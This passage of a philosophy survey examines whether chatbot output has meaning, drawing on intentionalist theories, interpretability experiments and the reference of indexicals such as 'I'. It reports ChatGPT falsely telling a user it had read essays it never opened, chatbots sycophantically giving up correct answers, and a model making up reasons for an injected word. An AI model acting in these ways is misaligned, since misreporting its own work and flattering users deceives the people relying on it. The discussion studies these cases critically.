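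A more basic objection is that designers don't choose what a language model says. Stone and Stojnić accept that form letters and railway signs can get their meaning from their design. Engineers build such systems to turn input data into sentences that report the data. Chatbots generally have no such data to report, and no set of rules connects their sentences to what they convey. When ChatGPT output "those pieces", apparently about Amanda Guinzburg's essays, no designer had decided that it needed to mention the essays or that those words would refer to them.

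This is a good objection to the claim that designers mean each sentence a model produces. But the designers of simpler devices don't choose every message either. A very precise thermometer may display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. Nickel describes computer-generated driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, in which step 110 is a warning about a roundabout on the way to Volgograd Street. Perhaps no person had considered those directions before, and no engineer decided on their content. The designers set only the general standard that the directions should match the roads.

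Developers set a general standard for chatbots too when they train them to give accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that success in this training depends on what the world is like. An answer that places Madrid in Portugal is wrong because Madrid is in Spain, no matter how often people have written otherwise.

A thermometer responds to the temperature each time it gives a reading, whereas a chatbot may produce a sentence about Peano without consulting any record of what he proved. This makes the chatbot less reliable, but it doesn't make its output meaningless. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees still gives a reading, which is false on a cold day.

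The designers' general intention gives us a reason to read a chatbot's output as English. But that intention doesn't determine what each sentence means, since raters must understand an answer before they can judge its accuracy.

### Machines as proxies

Some philosophers treat a machine as a proxy that speaks on behalf of a person or organization. Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. He doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves those details to her, but he is ultimately responsible for the purchase. Nickel suggests that a machine can similarly supply the content of a message, while the person or company using the machine gives the message its force, for example as a promise or an assertion.

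This arrangement can fail. If an automated system sells airline tickets without accounting for a recent price rise, the airline might claim that the sales don't reflect its intentions and are not binding. Nickel thinks that legal and institutional rules must partly settle who is responsible in such cases.

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, limit what a proxy can say. In their example, a tax official tells a Missouri resident that she paid $1,234 but owed $1,432, and must pay the remaining $198. The official doesn't need the complex intentions that Grice described, because Missouri's tax rules already commit the state to demanding the money and the official has the authority to act on that commitment.

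They next imagine an automatic traffic system that sends a driver a €50 fine after its cameras record the car going 100 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. They doubt that this system asserts anything, because it has goals but no mental representations of them. They argue that a more sophisticated police robot could make assertions and give warnings on behalf of its department, though they knew of no such robot. Even the simple traffic system does what they call "verbal signaling", because its designers built it to convey the information that its sentences encode.

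Tax rules determine what the official should demand from each taxpayer. An AI company has no comparable commitments about the history of logic, so it is hard to see its chatbot's sentence about Peano as an assertion on the company's behalf. This doesn't rule out that the chatbot speaks as a proxy, because Green and Michel offer only a sufficient condition for doing so. Their account of verbal signaling applies more easily, because developers do build chatbots to inform people. But it assumes that the sentences already encode information, so it doesn't explain how they get their meaning.

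Nickel's division between content and force has a similar limitation. We could use it to decide who must answer for the false sentence about Peano, but we need to know what the sentence means before we can call it false. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that proxies don't fully solve the problem of responsibility either, because the commitments and entitlements that speech creates hold between particular speakers.

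## The model has intentions or representations of its own

Some philosophers think a model can give its own sentences meaning, in which case the meaning doesn't have to come from authors or designers. Some of them credit models with beliefs and intentions much like ours. Others claim only that some of a model's internal states represent things in the world, as a brain state might represent an edge in front of someone. These claims need separate arguments, because a system could represent Madrid without intending to tell anyone about it.

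### From answering to intending

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what anyone can observe in a conversation, such as that a chatbot asked for the capital of Spain understands the question and answers it correctly. They then argue that some mental features imply others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and so believes them. Answering is an action, and actions have intentions behind them. They conclude that a system that answers our questions has beliefs and intentions.

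Cappelen and Dever imagine a man called Adam who accepts only the first step. He agrees that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has answered his question about Spain, but denies that Claude knows the answer. They object that we constantly infer knowledge from correct answers, and that exams would be pointless if we couldn't. If Claude doesn't know the answer, its success looks like a fluke, and Adam has no reason to consult it again.

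A pocket calculator poses a problem for this argument. It answers arithmetic questions reliably and not by luck, but few people would say it knows that 7 × 8 is 56. Its circuits are enough to explain its reliability. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a calculator doesn't understand questions and so doesn't really answer them. That is plausible, but the argument then depends entirely on the observation that a chatbot does understand.

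Cappelen and Dever defend the observation by arguing that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. We don't mistake refrigerators for thinkers, and they would put our reliability well above 99%. A possible counterexample is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by simple pattern matching, but they think it fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA lost patience after four of its sentences and asked to talk in person.

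This record is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who never confuses wine with water hasn't shown that they can detect alcohol-free wine. Refrigerators don't talk, and ELIZA talked badly enough for people to notice, so neither case shows how well people judge a system that developers have trained on human conversation until it talks well. A fluent answer from such a system is some evidence of understanding, but much weaker evidence than the same answer from a person.

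Cappelen and Dever treat conversation as evidence of a mind, and insist that they are not defining mental states by behaviour. They compare it to a knife in Jones's hand, which is evidence that he killed the person at his feet even though he could be innocent. They therefore think that imaginary machines that talk like people but have no minds show only that evidence can mislead. The best known of these machines is the philosopher Ned Block's, usually called Blockhead, which Millière and Buckner describe. A large team of people works out in advance a good reply to anything a judge might say, and Blockhead looks up the replies.

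They also answer the objection that a model's states have only derived meaning. Alex believes that quarks come in three colours, and she can think this because she learned the words from other people. If Alex can believe something whose content she borrowed, borrowed content alone shouldn't prevent a model from having beliefs. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that derived meaning excludes belief, but it doesn't establish that the model has beliefs, since a textbook on quarks also has derived content and has no beliefs.

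The argument is least specific about communicative intentions, the kind that matters most here. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what such an intention would be if ChatGPT had one. An action needs a goal, such as giving the right answer. Grice required speakers also to intend their audience to recognise what they are trying to do, and to respond partly for that reason.

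### Whatever explains the behaviour best

According to interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald define it, a system has beliefs or intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett, who defended a view of this kind, used the example of a chess computer. The best way to predict its moves is usually to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, under interpretationism, a system doesn't need to be conscious to have beliefs or intentions, and even very simple creatures can have them. They count invented names as some evidence that models have intentions.

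For an interpretationist, Blockhead has beliefs if beliefs explain its conversation well, so an interpretationist can't dismiss the conversation as misleading evidence. Most philosophers find it hard to accept that Blockhead has beliefs. One response is that the beliefs and intentions of the team that composed Blockhead's sentences explain the conversation better. They would also give the sentences a meaning. No team composed a language model's replies, so this response doesn't weaken the case for crediting models with beliefs.

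The case for attributing a belief to a model is stronger for some beliefs than for others. Suppose a model writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If it also names Peano when it drafts a quiz about famous proofs, and corrects a user who credits Gödel, a false belief about Peano explains a good deal of its behavior. But if it names Gödel when the question is reworded, that belief explains very little. It is easier to attribute the belief that Madrid is Spain's capital, because a model that gets this right in one context will usually also get it right in others, such as an itinerary or a crossword.

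Intentions are harder to identify this way. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if people produced such replies, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative and believed that their words achieved this. Frankish then asks which actions a model might be performing, and from which beliefs and desires. It might want to tell us the truth, or only to produce a reply that suits the conversation. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour only when the truth is unwelcome. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which chatbots often abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. Someone who wanted to tell us the truth wouldn't normally do that, although a timid person might. Interpretationists should therefore expect different verdicts on different models, and perhaps on the same model before and after further training.

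### Representing Madrid without telling anyone

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the weaker claim that a model's internal states can be about things outside language. They look for a connection between a state and the thing it represents, rather than between one representation and another. Linking the word "dog" to a stored picture of a dog, for example, doesn't explain what makes the picture about dogs. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that this is the connection that matters but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

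Their first condition is that the state carries information about the thing. That isn't enough for representation, because smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken about it. So they add a condition about the state's history. Cells in an early visual area of the brain respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they do. A cell that fires when there is no edge fails to do what evolution selected it for, so it misrepresents the scene. By the same reasoning, a state of a model represents something if it carries information about it and training preserved the state because that information helped the model succeed.

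A text-only model gets its information about Madrid indirectly, from people who have dealt with the city or with others who have. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later phase of training, in which developers reward accurate answers. Internal states that help a model place Madrid in Spain survive this training because Madrid is in Spain. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in restricted domains. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the position on the board and affect the moves they predict.

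They argue that resemblance alone can't determine what a model's representations are about. In an experiment they describe, researchers gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours and asked it for the codes of others. It did well, which suggests that its representations of colour words are arranged much as the colours are. But it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two sets of things, so the matching arrangement doesn't settle whether the representations are about colours.

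Training a model on sensory data wouldn't settle whether its outputs refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds of someone's experience. The network would have far more information about how a street in Madrid looks than a text-only model does, but it would still be predicting data that people had produced by interacting with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the answer depends on what training has selected the network's states to do.

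Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of the paper, objects that the same is true of a controller that keeps a machine at a set speed or temperature. Engineers tune the controller's internal states because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents temperature in a minimal sense, since they don't think that anything with representations must have a mind or understand language.

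A more serious difficulty is that training can reward only what raters or automatic checks accept as accurate. If raters share Luke's mistake about Peano, training will preserve a state that helps the model repeat it. We could describe that state as misrepresenting who proved the theorem, or as correctly representing what raters will approve. When approval and truth diverge, selection by raters doesn't determine which description is correct. The problem is smaller for tasks such as arithmetic and code, where a program checks the result.

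Even if a model's state represents Madrid, that state might not make the word "Madrid" refer to Madrid. The quiz contestant, for example, meant cats but produced a sentence about rats. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts. A state that leads a model to write "Madrid" could represent a category for which English has no word.

The weaker claim still bears on the argument that model output is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, and for them an implicit intention is just a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. If a model has a state that represents Madrid, and this state leads it to write "Madrid", it meets much of their requirement, though they would still want it to have information about what the word means in English.

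### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning depends on reference. They draw on conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. For example, we understand what a postage stamp is without having considered everything that could count as one. A country might make its stamps out of clear glass, sell them only online or make them larger than a house, and we would still recognise them because we know how stamps are related to payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, the equation *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration, and most people who understand it can't say what any of the three ultimately consists of.

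Text contains much evidence about how people's concepts are related, since those concepts shaped what people wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring these relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They conclude that we have to examine how a model's internal states are related to one another to find out whether it has meanings, because we can't determine this from its training objective or architecture.

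The theory works best for logical words, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an AND-gate, a circuit with the same structure as "and", doesn't mean anything. Its structure doesn't even determine whether it corresponds to "and" or "or". An AND-gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high stands for "true", it computes "and". If high stands for "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same circuit computes "or".

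Piantadosi and Hill can answer that a single gate has too small a role to mean "and", since a symbol does so only if it interacts properly with symbols for truth and falsity. But swapping "true" with "false" throughout a larger logical circuit again turns every "and" into "or" and leaves the structure intact. People's practice of putting sentences forward as true settles which meaning is right. They infer "Madrid is a capital" from "Madrid is a capital and Leeds is not", which is valid for "and" but not for "or". A model makes the same inference, and training rewards it for reaching truths. So the meaning of "and" in a model's output seems to depend on something like Coelho Mollo and Millière's history of selection as well as on structure, although they suggest that structure may be enough for logical words.

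Names are harder for the theory, because the role of "Peano" in a model with bad information could fit Gödel better than Peano. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, but for a name it is surely the most important part.

Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two things people mean when they deny that models have intentions. The first is that a model's words don't come from an internal representation of what the words mean, which Piantadosi and Hill dispute. The second is that the model doesn't plan what a sentence will achieve. Piantadosi and Hill thought in 2022 that models probably do some implicit planning, and researchers have since looked for it.

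### Experiments on what happens inside

The linguist and computer scientist Ellie Pavlick has argued, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that we should settle such questions by studying models' representations and not by thought experiment alone. Cappelen and Dever are more doubtful. If a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, it wouldn't follow that you were thinking about Argentina. An observer who labels a pattern has to justify the label. The most useful experiments therefore also alter the pattern, to see whether the output changes as it should if the label is right.

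Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found activity corresponding to possible rhymes, including "rabbit", at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic, where they work, reports that they had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, adding activity for a chosen word made the line end in that word about 70% of the time.

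The second result is stronger because the model built a whole line to arrive at a word that the researchers had chosen, which is good evidence that it can plan a word in advance. The plan doesn't have to be elaborate. *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares planning across a wider range of models, points out that much simpler programs have also produced rhyming verse. Choosing "rabbit" for its sound also doesn't require any view about what a reader will think. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that a system that outputs one token at a time can't plan beyond the next one.

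Several studies bear on whether models represent facts. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell recorded the internal activity of models processing true and false sentences, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on that activity to tell the true sentences from the false ones. It was right 71–83% of the time, depending on the model. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that such probes did badly on sentences containing "not", which suggests that the probes were partly detecting something other than truth. A year later, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failure. They found one direction in models' internal activity that separated true from false sentences generally, and another whose relation to truth reversed when a sentence was negated. A probe that took both directions into account classified simple statements with 94% accuracy.

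A probe might still detect a difference that the model never uses. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out four tests for counting a state as a belief. Such states should generally be true where we would expect the system to be right, be consistent with one another, and work across different subjects, and the system should use them to produce its output. Kenneth Li and colleagues found some evidence of use in 2023. When they shifted a model's activity along directions associated with truth while it answered questions that invite common misconceptions, its share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. These results make it reasonable to say that models represent some facts as facts. They leave open whether a state tracks truth itself or what reliable writers generally agree on. The two are the same for Madrid but could differ where a mistake is widespread.

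Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tests something closer to intention. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply, for example "bread" in answer to a sentence about a crooked painting, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added activity for "bread" to the model's processing before the reply. This time the model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Adding activity for an unrelated word did not have this effect.

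The text of the conversation was the same both times, so the model's answer depended on its earlier internal activity. People also judge whether they meant a word partly by comparing it with what they were about to say. But the model was wrong to accept "bread", because Lindsey had put the word there. The model may have checked only whether the word fitted its earlier activity. In a related test, Lindsey added activity for a concept and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. At most, the study provides evidence about whether a model can keep track of its plan for a word.

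Other researchers have tried to translate internal activity into English. In *Activation Oracles*, from December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They tested it on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and it could often identify the word. But a language model may produce a plausible answer whether or not the activity supports it, so we would need independent evidence if such a tool reported that a chatbot intended its reader to recognise its purpose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would add that the report meant nothing, because a language model produced it.

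### What an intention to be recognised would look like

None of these experiments tests for the intention Grice described. His contrast between a photograph and a drawing suggests a way to test for it. Suppose a model is helping an engineer and has worked out that a bridge is unsafe. It could send her the sensor readings, which would convince her wherever they came from. Or it could write "The bridge is unsafe", which will convince her only if she takes somebody to be telling her so.

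Researchers would look for an internal state that tracks whether the engineer will take the text as an attempt to inform her. They would have to distinguish it from states that track whether she trusts the sender or already believes that the bridge is unsafe. They could then alter only the first state, so that the model processed the situation as if she would mistake its message for filler text. If the model then sent the readings rather than relying on the bare statement, and did so across many subjects and wordings, that would be strong evidence that it had been relying on her to recognise its purpose.

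Watching what the model writes wouldn't be enough, because its training text contains many examples of people adding evidence when they expect to be misunderstood. A sceptic who said that the internal state was only part of a better imitation would have to explain how it differed from the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to Sita.

### Reward and role play

Stone and Stojnić give reasons to expect that current chatbots would fail such a test. Training may simply reward agreeable words rather than conveying any particular proposition. If a user who thinks P is right asks whether it is P or Q, a sycophantic system might begin its answer with "Yes" in either case. The rewards also reflect the preferences of many paid raters, not the current reader's state of mind.

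They add that an intention involves commitment. Someone who intends to catch the 10.15 to Leeds stops considering plans that would make them miss it. Systems trained by reward learn to make choices that score well, but it isn't clear that they commit to anything.

These are good reasons for doubt, but we can't tell what training produces just from what it rewards. Natural selection favoured creatures that left descendants, and it produced humans, who also intend to do things unrelated to reproduction, such as writing poems. The rhyme experiment also found a modest kind of commitment, since a model that had settled on "rabbit" chose the rest of the line to fit. That doesn't resolve Stone and Stojnić's main doubt, which is about commitment to a message rather than to a word.

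Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest instead, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), that a chatbot plays a character, such as a helpful assistant, and that the beliefs and intentions we seem to see belong to the character. In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model playing a character who has thought of an object may answer just as well without having chosen one itself. If we ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate its reply, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers.

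The example is a good reason not to infer intentions from a transcript. If GPT-4 played the "Marion Starlight" game in this way, it had nobody in mind when it began the description. But the result depends on the system. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and they can choose an object there. Even without written reasoning, models sometimes choose in advance, since "rabbit" was active before the second line began.

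Role play also doesn't fully separate the character from the model. Sherlock Holmes's plans exist only in the stories, because Conan Doyle did the planning. When a chatbot's character plans a rhyme, the model's own activity selects "rabbit", with no novelist to do the planning. For some activities, playing the part well amounts to doing the activity. Someone who pretends to be a chess master by consistently finding the best moves is playing master-level chess. Intending to be understood may be different, since an actor can deliver a warning on stage without meaning to warn anybody, although the words keep their ordinary English meaning.

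## What "I", "here" and "she" refer to in model output

Someone who thinks that a model's words get their reference from the language, or from the language's history, can explain what "Madrid" refers to in a model's output. "I" is harder to explain because its referent depends on who uses it, so English has a rule for "I" but no fixed referent.

Frege pointed out that when a sentence contains a word like "I" or "today", its wording alone doesn't express the whole thought. Someone who says "It is raining today" has to use "yesterday" to express the same thought the next day. To grasp the thought, we need to know when the person spoke and, if the sentence contains "I", who spoke. A model's output always has a date, but it is less clear that it has a speaker.

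### Rules and recordings

David Kaplan built a theory around this observation in "Demonstratives" (1989). Michaelson, in *Shifty Characters*, explains that each of these words has a rule for finding its referent in the context. "I" refers to the speaker or writer, "here" to the place and "now" to the time. The rules don't depend on what the speaker has in mind, so a man who believes he is Napoleon and says "I am hungry" still refers to himself. If a cup and a spoon are both on the table, though, no such rule determines which one "that" refers to, and most theories appeal to the speaker's intention.

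Kaplan's rules make "I am here now" true whenever anyone says it, and "I am not here now" false. Yet when an answering machine plays "I am not here now" to a caller, most people judge it true. Sidelle (1991), in *The Answering Machine Paradox*, suggests that people who record such a message are arranging to make an utterance later, when somebody calls. Similarly, someone who plants a bomb on a plane destroys the plane later, when the bomb goes off, perhaps thousands of miles away. On this view, "here" refers to the place of the later utterance, so people who move house can keep their old message.

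Stefano Predelli proposed instead that we apply Kaplan's rules to the context the speaker intends. This makes reference depend on the speaker's intentions again, with some odd results. Suppose a man leaves a note saying "I am not here now" and expects his wife to read it at five. She reads it at ten, when he is asleep upstairs. On Predelli's proposal, "now" refers to five o'clock, so the note is true, but she will surely think it is out of date.

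Michaelson thinks the rules for what words like "I" and "here" refer to vary with the technology. On an answering machine, "I" refers to the owner of the line, and "here" and "now" refer to where and when the message plays. On a postcard, "It is beautiful here now" is about the place and time of writing. When a device is new, people could use these words on it in several ways, but once most people follow one pattern, anyone who departs from it will be misunderstood. Michaelson admits that "owner" isn't quite right, because "I" on an employee's work voicemail doesn't refer to the company.

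Printed messages raise a similar question about "you". In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Andy Egan discusses a roadside billboard that reads "Jesus loves you". Stone and Stojnić compare it with a bank's form letter, whose designers never met the customers it addresses. Nobody behind the billboard had a particular motorist in mind, but each passing motorist can correctly take "you" to refer to them. The "you" in a chatbot's reply is even easier to interpret, because the reply follows a message from a particular user.

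These precedents show that a word can pick out someone whom nobody had in mind, but not that it can do so without any intentions at all, since somebody recorded the greeting and put up the billboard. Sidelle's solution would be hard to extend to chatbots, because nobody arranges each of their utterances. Michaelson's is more promising because it relies on a settled practice, and people now have a lot of experience reading what chatbots write.

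### Who was wearing the red glasses

The rule for "she" does much less than the rule for "I". It requires someone female but doesn't say which one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give this example:

"Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses."

Most readers will assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if we know that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, we naturally take the second sentence to be about Sita. It could even mean that one woman was wearing the other's glasses. As with "bat", Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only a speaker's intention could select one of these readings, so they would call the same text meaningless if a model produced it.

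They consider the reply that a model can't point at anyone, so its pronouns must refer to someone the text mentions. That doesn't settle which woman "she" refers to here, because the text mentions both. The reply is also out of date, since a model can now write "She is wearing red glasses" about the only woman in a photograph a user uploaded.

If neither woman was wearing glasses, the second sentence is false on every reading, so calling it "meaningless" is again too strong. But the sentence says one definite thing only if something determines who "she" refers to.

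Stone and Stojnić think the rules of English play a much larger part in determining what a pronoun refers to than people realise. On their theory, a pronoun refers to the most prominent candidate that fits its grammar, and prominence depends partly on how the sentences are connected. They borrow an example of such a connection from the linguist Jerry Hobbs. In "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there", the second sentence explains the first. If the second sentence is changed to "He likes spinach", readers look for an explanation and can't find one.

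The connection between two clauses can change what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz poked someone because of the tickling. If the sentence compares what Phil did with what Liz did, "him" refers to Stanley, because "Stanley" and "him" are both direct objects.

An intentionalist could say that these connections are only clues to whom the speaker meant. Stone and Stojnić reply with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this sentence wrong, and it sounds as if the speaker has called Reagan "her" by mistake. If readers were only trying to work out what the speaker meant, they should easily arrive at Thatcher, who is the only woman mentioned and the subject of the first half. Yet the sentence still sounds wrong after the speaker explains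 that they meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić infer that when two clauses are parallel, a rule of English makes the pronoun refer to whoever has the matching position. (The sentence becomes acceptable if the speaker stresses "her", but they argue that the two halves are then no longer parallel in the same way.)

This is good evidence that intending to refer to Thatcher isn't enough to do so. A sceptic might suspect that the effect comes from a strong expectation rather than a rule, because readers already expect "him" when they reach the last word. Stone and Stojnić answer that such effects differ between languages, which is more typical of conventions than of general habits of thought.

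The example is weaker evidence that intentions are unnecessary. According to Stone and Stojnić, the sentence about Phil and Stanley has two possible structures, and each determines who "him" refers to. But they don't explain what gives a particular occurrence of the sentence one structure rather than the other. When a person says it, the obvious answer is that the speaker intended to describe a retaliation or to make a comparison. If so, the theory still needs the speaker's intention to determine the structure, and through it the referent.

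Stojnić's account of words suggests instead that the process that produces a sentence may select its structure, just as it selects one of the two words spelled "bat". A model might have an internal state that represents the poke as a retaliation when it writes "him". Researchers could look for such a state and alter it, to see whether the story then continues with Stanley, rather than Phil, rubbing his ribs. But a model might also write the sentence without selecting a structure.

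Even knowing how two sentences are connected may not be enough to tell who a pronoun refers to. Suppose a user asks how Sita managed to recognise Maya from so far away, and a model answers, "She was wearing her red glasses." The answer is clearly an explanation, but Sita's glasses might have helped her to see, or Maya's might have made her easy to recognise. Unless the rest of the conversation or the model's internal activity determines which explanation is meant, Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem to be right that there is no fact about who "she" is.

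Such cases are unusual, though. In another of their examples, "Sita dropped the plate. It shattered.", "it" clearly refers to the plate. Avoiding pronouns wouldn't help chatbots much, either. ChatGPT's excuse for not mentioning details from one of Amanda Guinzburg's essays was "I never saw them". Stone and Stojnić point out that repeating the noun phrase instead of using "them" would make the excuse longer but no better.

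### Where a chatbot's "here" is

Baggio and Murphy can't say where a model is, so they doubt that models can use "here" and "now" to refer. They also ask who "us" and "them" could refer to in a machine's output.

"Here" often doesn't require a location. When ChatGPT told Guinzburg "I owe you a full, honest response here", the word meant something like "in this conversation". The reference is less clear if a chatbot writes "It's sunny here today" to a user in Leeds. It may be sunny at the data centre and raining in Leeds, and users have no settled practice for deciding which place counts. Perhaps "here" refers to nowhere. An answering machine's "here" is clearer because callers know they are phoning somebody's home.

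"Now" causes less trouble. If a chatbot names the wrong person as the current prime minister because its training text is a year old, we say the answer is out of date, and therefore false, rather than taking "current" to refer to last year. "Us" normally includes the speaker, so "Most of us sleep badly in hot weather" is a strange thing for a chatbot to write, though readers will probably take it to be about people in general.

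### Who read the essay

To apply Kaplan's rule for "I", we need to know who or what the speaker is. Suppose a chatbot writes "I read your essay". Some people will deny that any software can read, but let us count processing a text as reading it, so that only "I" is in question. The user might have pasted the essay into the same conversation. Or the user might have pasted it into a separate conversation yesterday, with nothing carried over to today's. Or, as happened to Guinzburg, the user might have sent only a link that the software never opened. Whether the sentence is true depends on what "I" refers to:

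| "I" refers to | Essay pasted into this conversation | Essay pasted into yesterday's conversation | Link never opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| the network | true | true | false, unless the essay was in its training text |
| the computer running it | true | true only if the same computer handled both | false |
| this conversation's series of computations | true | false | false |
| a fictional character | true in the fiction | depends on the fiction | possibly true in the fiction |
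| the company | false, unless its software reads on its behalf | the same | false |
| nothing | neither | neither | neither |

David Chalmers discusses several of these candidates in "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), though his main question is what users are talking to, not what "I" means. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarises Chalmers's reasons for rejecting two of them. The network is a poor candidate because it is only a set of numbers, which can't compute anything until a computer runs it. A particular computer is a poor candidate too, because it serves many users at once and the company can move a conversation to another machine without the user noticing. It would be strange if the truth of "I read your essay" depended on which machine was free.

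A better candidate is what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. But a company can also switch models partway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore prefers a "thread". Each time the user sends a message, the system passes the conversation so far to the instance that will answer. That instance succeeds the previous one, and a thread is a series of instances linked in this way. According to a Lehigh University lecture abstract, Chalmers holds that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads".

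*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues for the virtual instance instead, and accepts that a conversation may then involve more than one mind. The two views give different results if one model processes the user's essay, the user then mentions its title, and a second model takes over and writes "I read your essay before you told me the title". The sentence is true if "I" refers to the thread, but false if it refers to the second model's instance, which received the essay and the title together. Most users would count the sentence as true, so the thread is the better candidate for what "I" refers to, even if *Where is the Mind?* is right about minds.

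Congdon objects that a company could switch models after every token and still get a coherent reply, and concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens. The words "I" and "read" in the same sentence would then have different sources. We attribute whole sentences to speakers, so Congdon's example seems a better reason to choose the longer series than to give it up.

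Baggio and Murphy suggest that the characters a model plays, rather than the model, might be members of a linguistic community. They still doubt that "I" refers, because neither the model nor the character occupies the right kind of space. But the rule for "I" requires a speaker but not a place, so their worry applies better to "here".

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's "I" starts out as a character's. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examines Pythia, a family of models that have had only the first phase of training. In 42,500 samples, one of these models wrote as an AI in the first person 62 times. Of 765 such cases in a set of tests, 74% came when the model was continuing a story about a chatbot. After further training, a model answered questions as an AI itself. The paper warns against reading too much into this change, because a novelist who switches from "he" to "I" hasn't become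 the character.

The warning is fair, but it is awkward to treat "I" as always fictional. A detective in a novel can truly say, within the story, that he has read a letter that never existed. If the "I" in ChatGPT's "I am actually reading them" referred to a fictional editor, the sentence could be true in the same way, and Guinzburg could complain only that she hadn't asked for fiction. It is more natural to call the sentence false. The fictional reading is much better when a user asks for a story.

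The company is an unlikely referent for a different reason. A bank can say "We have read your letter" if one of its employees has read it, but the company's employees may not have read the essay at all. A company speaking for itself would also normally use "we", and the voicemail example suggests that owning the equipment isn't enough to make the company the referent of "I".

"I" can refer to something that can't talk. A car might have two bumper stickers, "I'm electric" and "I brake for horses". The first is about the car and the second is about the driver, and readers work this out from what each sentence says. So even if a chatbot isn't a speaker, it doesn't follow that its "I" refers to nothing. If it did refer to nothing, "I read your essay" would be neither true nor false, even when the essay was never opened. People wrote the stickers, though, so the example doesn't show that "I" can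 refer without anyone's intentions.

Murray Shanahan argues for a similar flexibility in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025). If a chatbot writes "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", the "I" must refer to something beyond the conversation, because any improvement will come in later training. But a chatbot that explains what it meant by an earlier remark is talking about the current conversation, and could reasonably deny having made a remark that appears in another conversation. Shanahan thinks we don't have to choose one referent for every use of "I" and can sometimes accept the ambiguity.

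Ordinary users probably haven't chosen one either. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that people who say a reply "sounds like Claude" are not identifying a technical level such as a model or a thread, since most of them don't know enough about how the system works. If users' practice gives "I" its referent, as Michaelson's theory would suggest, we shouldn't expect the referent to be more precise than that practice. The imprecision matters little when the essay is in the conversation, because "I read your essay" is then true whether "I" refers to the network, the computer or the thread. It matters more when the essay was in yesterday's conversation. A user who is told "I read your essay" will expect useful comments, and a thread that has never received the essay can't provide them, which is a good reason to call the sentence false.

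Some chatbots save notes between conversations, which complicates this. If a note records that the user shared an essay yesterday, along with its main points, "I read your essay" seems much closer to true, just as people can say they have read a book they remember only from their diary. Chalmers's definition doesn't quite cover this case, because one instance passes the whole conversation to the next, and a note contains much less. To treat the two conversations as having one speaker, he would have to say how much of the first must carry over to the second.

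## Whether output can be true when nobody asserts it

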